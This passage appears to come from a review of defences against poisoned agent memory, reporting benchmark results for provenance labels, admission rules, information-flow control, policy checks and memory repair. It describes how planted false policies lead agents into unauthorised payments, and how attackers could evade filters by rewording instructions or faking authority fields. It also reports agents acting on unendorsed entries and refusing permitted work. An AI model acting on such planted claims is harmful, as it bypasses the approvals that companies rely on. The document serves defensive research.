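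To measure how much the defence impaired ordinary work, Torres and colleagues used answer quality and tool use instead of a legitimate-action rate. With the defence, the agents' answers to questions about a simulated working week matched the reference answers slightly less well, typically by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated attackers did not know about the defence, but an attacker who knew the checklist could write entries to pass it. The researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

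### Telling the writer whose permissions count

Cerruti and colleagues tried a simpler safeguard in EAL-Bench, which tests whether agents keep accurate records of changing permissions. At every memory update, they instructed the writer to record only permissions that an authorised approver had granted.

| Domain | Unauthorised-action rate, before → after | Legitimate-action rate, before → after |
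|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 26.6% → 8.5% | 96.2% → 98.5% |
| Finance | 45.9% → 11.8% | 98.8% → 99.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 10.5% → 20.4% | 88.4% → 78.7% |

The instruction reduced misread restatements, the main error in procurement and finance. But it made rejected edits, the main error in cybersecurity, about 1.7 times as common on the updates that mattered. Doubling the memory's capacity did not remove most of this extra harm, because the rejected edits were malformed rather than too long. Cerruti and colleagues could not explain why the instruction had this effect. A company would need to know which kind of error its agent makes before adding such an instruction.

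Source filtering enforces a similar rule in software. The filter keeps a saved permission only if every message it cites comes from someone who can grant permissions. Filtering reduced the unauthorised-action rate from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also reduced the legitimate-action rate from 93.1% to 53.2%. These figures pool all requests, so the starting rates differ from the averages across domains. The filter deleted valid permissions whenever the writer had also cited a colleague. For example, the accounts agent could lose its genuine $5,000 limit because the entry also cited a colleague's reminder about it. Some false permissions survived because they cited the right approver but misstated what that person had allowed or whether the permission was still in force.

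With event-based memory, the memory-writing model reports only what changed in each new block of messages, and ordinary code adds the change to a permanent log and works out the current permissions. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.0% to 68.6%. The main problem was missed changes. If the model missed a grant, the agent refused permitted work, and if it missed a revocation, the old permission stayed active. In finance, the agent carried out only 24% of permitted requests with this method and 28% with source filtering. Neither method improved results in cybersecurity.

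Cerruti and colleagues also had each writer produce several versions of its memory and choose the best. In procurement, going from one version to eight reduced unauthorised actions from 11.3% to 8.5% and raised legitimate ones from 92.6% to 94.8%. At least one of the eight was completely correct in 54.2% of cases, but the writers chose a correct one in only 23.8%. When a separate model made the choice, it chose a correct one in only 25.0%.

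### Admitting claims to a shared memory

A false claim does more damage in a memory that many agents read, and those agents can make it look better supported by repeating it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for what enters such a memory. In each simulation, six agents read their own sources and the shared memory for six rounds and proposed claims to add. Another model then answered a question using only the shared memory. If the memory contained a false claim and nothing that disputed it, this model repeated the claim in 97–99% of tests.

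The table shows the shares of false claims and of true claims that each of four admission rules let in when the agents ran on two of the four models tested.

| Admission rule | Qwen3.5-9B: false | Qwen3.5-9B: true | Claude Opus 5: false | Claude Opus 5: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any supporting source and no contradiction | 100% | 96.4% | 67.2% | 52.9% |
| A language model decides | 100% | 100% | 47.3% | 43.5% |
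| Two independent sources | 30.6% | 12.7% | 25.0% | 10.8% |
| An authoritative source and no contradiction | 16.1% | 48.1% | 12.0% | 34.8% |

Only the last rule admitted a clearly larger share of true claims than of false ones. With that rule, the model gave the false answer to 6–9% of questions, compared with 22–47% under the other rules that admitted enough claims to be useful. Requiring two independent sources excluded more true claims than false ones. That requirement would work particularly badly for company policy, because a genuine approval limit may have only one original source, the finance department.

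The successful rule relies on a field that states the type of source for each claim. Li and colleagues found that the rule did not consistently reject false paraphrases labelled authoritative in that field, so an attacker who can fill in the field can get a false claim admitted. The rule also excluded more than half of the true claims, which could leave agents without information they need. Li and colleagues measured what entered memory and how a model answered questions, so their percentages do not show how many forbidden payments an agent would make.

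### Labels that stay with each entry

A system can save a doubtful claim with a label that limits its use, instead of rejecting it. Zhan and colleagues tested this in AuthMem-Bench, where the same claim comes either from a user who can authorise an action or from a source that cannot. They stored the authority label (Authorized, Attested or Unendorsed) in a separate field and showed it to the agent with the entry. The table gives averages for seven models that received a prepared memory.

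| What the agent received | Unauthorised-action rate | Legitimate-action rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entry without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The same entry with a general warning | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The same entry with a label from conservative joining | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The same entry with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Entry with its source in words and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

A general warning that memories might be distorted or unreliable roughly halved the rates of both unauthorised and permitted actions, because the agent still could not tell good entries from bad ones. Conservative joining gives every entry the most restrictive label that any source in the conversation would require, so a single tool result could be enough to mark the user's own instructions as Unendorsed. With this method, agents took unauthorised actions as rarely as they did with correct labels,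 but they did hardly any permitted work.

When shown a correct label, six of the seven models each carried out at most 1.7% of the forbidden requests. GPT-5.4 mini carried out 33.1%, and 13.4% when the entry also included its source in words. The label only informed the agent, so its effect depended on whether the model acted on it.

A deployed system would not have the benchmark's correct labels, so Zhan and colleagues also tested an automatic method. After the system saved an entry, a model identified the message that mainly supported it. Ordinary code then converted that message's role into a label, so the model never set an entry's authority directly. On 4,453 saved memories, the labels matched the reference labels 98.7% of the time and assigned too much authority 0.6% of the time.

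With these predicted labels, the unauthorised-action rate in the full process fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while the legitimate-action rate barely changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%. This is the best result for any safeguard in the benchmark, but it does not show that the method never fails. Only 70 of the 350 pairs came from histories reserved for the final test. Even if those cases were independent, a true failure rate of about 4% could still produce no failures among them. Zhan and colleagues had also chosen the agent's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it responded well to labels in earlier tests.

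The agent still completed only 40% of permitted requests, partly because the labels could not restore claims that the system had failed to save.

### Information-flow control across sessions

Information-flow control, an older security technique, can enforce such labels in software. It labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything computed from that data, and blocks an action if the labels do not meet the action's requirements. FIDES, published by Costa and colleagues in 2025, applies this to agents. It tracks integrity (how far the data is trusted) and confidentiality (who may see it). For example, if a payment depends on an account number from an untrusted e-mail, the software can block the payment even if the model requests it.

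According to Ahad and colleagues, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. But it keeps its labels only while a session is running. In their own test, a document entered memory in one session and the agents retrieved it in the next. FIDES had lost the label in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. FIDES was not designed to protect memory carried between sessions, so the result shows a gap in its coverage rather than a failure of the technique.

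Ahad and colleagues extended the idea to stored memory with two changes. When someone uploads an outside document, the software labels it "external" in its metadata. When an agent retrieves the document, the software removes any instructions to include particular data fields before the agent reads it. This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks (97.3%).

That figure covers only attacks that Ahad and colleagues wrote themselves, and it doesn't measure how often the filter blocks permitted work. This matters because another defence they tested, A-MemGuard, blocked eight of ten genuine regulatory documents and still missed half of the attacks. The filter from Ahad and colleagues also applies only to instructions about data fields. It would probably leave "Invoices under $10,000 need no second approval" untouched, because it doesn't mention including any data.

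Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reword an instruction to avoid the filter. An agent could also summarise an external document and save the summary as internal, which would remove the label. Agents running gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-7B still disclosed identifiers from health records after the filter had worked correctly. The researchers attribute this to the models' size, but the defence mostly worked with Llama-3.1-8B, which is only slightly larger than Mistral-7B.

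### Tying authority to the origin of a claim

Once a model has rewritten a claim, a system cannot reliably trace it to its source by comparing texts. Suppose the system keeps a list of sentences from untrusted sources, including a supplier's claim that "Invoices under $10,000 need no second approval". The agent saves this as "One signature is enough for payments below ten thousand dollars". A search for the original words would miss the saved version. A search for similar meanings would also flag the company's own approval rules, because they concern the same subject.

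Digital signatures have a similar limit. They can prove that nobody has changed a text, but rewriting is meant to change it. If the agent signs the new sentence, the signature proves only that the agent wrote it. The system therefore has to record which sources the agent used and apply their restrictions to the new sentence.

Louck's design in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* binds each memory to its origin when the system writes it. An entry consists of

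(content, origin, scope, t_write, act_class),

where t_write is the time of writing and act_class states whether the entry may inform an answer, support an action or do neither. The origin is the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted external source. A monitor outside the model sets it from the channel through which the text arrived and ignores what the text claims about itself. A heading such as "Finance policy:" therefore has no effect on the origin.

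The design aims to guarantee that untrusted content cannot cause a consequential action unless independent trusted evidence supports it or the user newly authorises that action. This guarantee depends on the monitor identifying every channel correctly, for example through signed tool responses. It also doesn't cover ordinary answers, so the agent could still tell an employee about the $10,000 limit, and the employee might then make the payment by hand.

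Xu and colleagues propose a similar system that explicitly handles rewritten memories. The platform stores each memory's source, level of trust and history of changes in fields that the model cannot edit, along with a flag for anything derived from outside content. If a summary combines the user's words with text from a web page, the web text still cannot authorise a high-risk action. Before such an action, fixed code checks which memory supports each detail, such as the payee of a transfer, and whether that memory has enough authority. A user can raise a memory's authority only through a confirmation, which the platform records for a specific user, target, level of risk and scope, so confirming one supplier's bank details would not make another supplier's details trustworthy.

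Ouyang and Hou's *MemLineage* (2026) combines signatures with a record of how memory entries derive from one another. The host software holds the signing keys for the user, the agent and any outside tool that may write to memory. As Chu describes it, the system verifies entries when the agent retrieves them and uses their lineage to decide whether to allow a sensitive action.

### Checking before the agent acts

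A rule from the right source can still be out of date, so the harness can check the company's current policy before a consequential payment instead of relying on memory. The agent submits the supplier, the amount and the approvals it already has. Code outside the model looks up the rule that applies, then makes the payment, blocks it or sends it to someone who can approve it. The agent can use its memory to prepare the request, but the memory doesn't affect the decision.

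In EAL-Bench, replacing faulty permission records with correct ones almost eliminated unauthorised actions. This is indirect evidence that checking permissions against a policy register would help. But a real register could be out of date or omit exceptions, and the check would then repeat those errors.

Chu describes PlanFence, in which an agent's plan cites the records it used. Before an external action, the software validates only the records that could affect that action, rather than everything in memory. If the software cannot finish validating them, the agent has to make a new plan or stop.

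Fei and colleagues designed a gate for a related problem, in which the security tool Progent treated compaction summaries as the user's own words. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. During compaction, it copies these messages word for word and records their order and number. Before Progent decides what the agent may do, the gate checks that the messages are genuine, complete and in order, and passes only those messages to Progent. If a check fails, Progent permits no actions. The agent still reads the summary, so it keeps the background it needs.

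Without the completeness check, an attacker could leave out a later message in which the user cancelled a payment. Simpler fixes did not work. When Fei and colleagues told the model to omit account numbers and other identifiers from its summaries, Progent still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking cases. With the gate, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked cases, though with so few cases the true rate of successful attacks could plausibly be as high as about 7%. The gate also withstood eight attacks designed to defeat it. An attacker can still stop the agent from working by damaging the records, because the gate then permits nothing.

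Authenticating the user's words would not establish the approval limit, because an employee's request to pay an invoice does not change finance's policy. The company would also have to designate its policy register as a trusted source. Fei and colleagues apply trust to each field separately, so the gate could accept the register's limit while ignoring a comment field that suppliers can edit.

If the register has no clear answer, the agent can ask a person who has the authority to decide, which the employee who requested the payment may not have. The approval should apply only to that payment. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, agents applied a user's waiver of confirmation for minor chores to high-stakes tasks, and an approval saved as a general rule could be extended in the same way. The question should include the amount, the payee and the source of any rule the agent relies on.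 Asking "Company policy allows this payment. Proceed?" would only pass the false claim on to the approver.

Frequent questions also take up people's time and may lead them to approve requests without reading them. A policy lookup can easily handle routine payments, leaving people to decide the unclear and expensive ones.

### Repairing the memory

Blocking a payment does not remove the false entry that led to it. To find the entry responsible, Ahad and colleagues removed entries one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, until the violation disappeared. The method identified the right document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. The attack scenarios drew on only eight false documents in total, so the method could perform differently on other false policies.

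The company then has to remove what the agent derived from the entry. In Chu's tests with hospital records, the software tracked what came from each document, so after a change it could recompute only the affected entries, leave them out, or rebuild the whole memory. A fact also supported by another valid document was supposed to remain.

For the accounts agent, removing the supplier's guide should also remove the saved $10,000 limit and any summary that repeats it. If there is a note that the agent paid $8,200 "in line with policy", the company should keep the record of the payment, but the agent should no longer treat it as a precedent.

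Recomputing only the affected entries used 5–10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding everything. But creating, repairing and using the memory still took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading the current documents, which were short. When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens in total than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Rereading only the relevant documents always used the fewest tokens.

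Rereading may also be more accurate. When a prescription's strength changed, both models reported the new value for all 13 patients if they reread the documents, but for only eight or nine if they used rebuilt or repaired memory, although the memory contained the new value each time. The comparison covered few patients and two small models, and the differences in overall success were not statistically significant. Still, an approval policy is usually short, so an agent may do better to read the current version before a payment than to rely on memory.

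An agent that must keep notes on permissions can regularly rebuild them from the original messages. Cerruti and colleagues did this after every three blocks of messages.

| Domain | Unauthorised-action rate, before → after | Legitimate-action rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 26.6% → 5.6% | 96.2% → 96.6% |
| Finance | 45.9% → 0.7% | 98.8% → 98.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 10.5% → 6.6% | 88.4% → 92.7% |

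Rebuilding the memory from the original messages reduced unauthorised actions in every domain without reducing legitimate ones. The company had to keep those messages, and the writer had to read up to three times as many tokens. The results also depended on timing. In one set of procurement runs, the unauthorised-action rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading message, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The finance histories happened to end with a rebuild, so the finance result may look better than it would at other times.

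EAL-Bench contains no attackers. If the original history includes a planted claim, rebuilding from it could restore the claim, so the history also needs reliable records of who wrote each message.

### How the measured results compare

The table lists the safeguards tested in EAL-Bench and AuthMem-Bench. Results for the writer instruction and rebuilding are averages across the three domains.

| Test | Safeguard | Where it acts | Unauthorised-action rate | Legitimate-action rate |
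|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL-Bench | Writer instruction | Saving | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |
| EAL-Bench | Source filtering | Saving | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
| EAL-Bench | Event-based memory | Saving | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
| EAL-Bench | Rebuilding every three blocks | Repair | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |
| AuthMem-Bench, prepared memory | General warning | Recall | 50.3% → 26.2% | 49.4% → 26.1% |
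| AuthMem-Bench, prepared memory | Conservative joining | Storing and recall | 50.3% → 5.1% | 49.4% → 5.1% |
| AuthMem-Bench, prepared memory | Correct labels | Storing and recall | 50.3% → 5.8% | 49.4% → 53.9% |
| AuthMem-Bench, full process | Predicted labels | Storing and recall | 16.9% → 0.0% | 39.7% → 40.0% |

Comparisons between methods make sense only within the same test. For example, source filtering and correct labels both ended with a legitimate-action rate of about 53%, but source filtering had reduced the rate substantially, while correct labels had slightly increased it.

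### The $8,200 invoice with labels and a check

Suppose the accounts agent reads the false $10,000 limit in a supplier's guide. The harness records that the guide came from an untrusted external source. When the agent saves the limit, the system labels the entry Unendorsed and links it to the guide. The agent can reword the entry but cannot change its label or link.

Weeks later, an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier $8,200. The harness retrieves the entry with its label. The entry cannot justify skipping an approval, but a less careful model might propose the payment anyway, as GPT-5.4 mini often did in AuthMem-Bench.

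The harness then checks the proposed payment against the company's policy register, which requires a second approval above $5,000. It holds the payment and sends the invoice and the register's rule to a finance manager. If the manager approves, the system records the approval for this invoice only, and the agent pays. The company can also use the link to the supplier's guide to find the false entry and remove it, along with anything derived from it.

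An invoice for $3,000 would pass the same check without a second approval, so the safeguard would not delay it. If the harness could not reach the register, it would hold both payments until someone in finance reviewed them. If finance later raised the limit to $10,000, the agent could pay an $8,200 invoice without a second approval, on the authority of the register rather than the supplier's guide.
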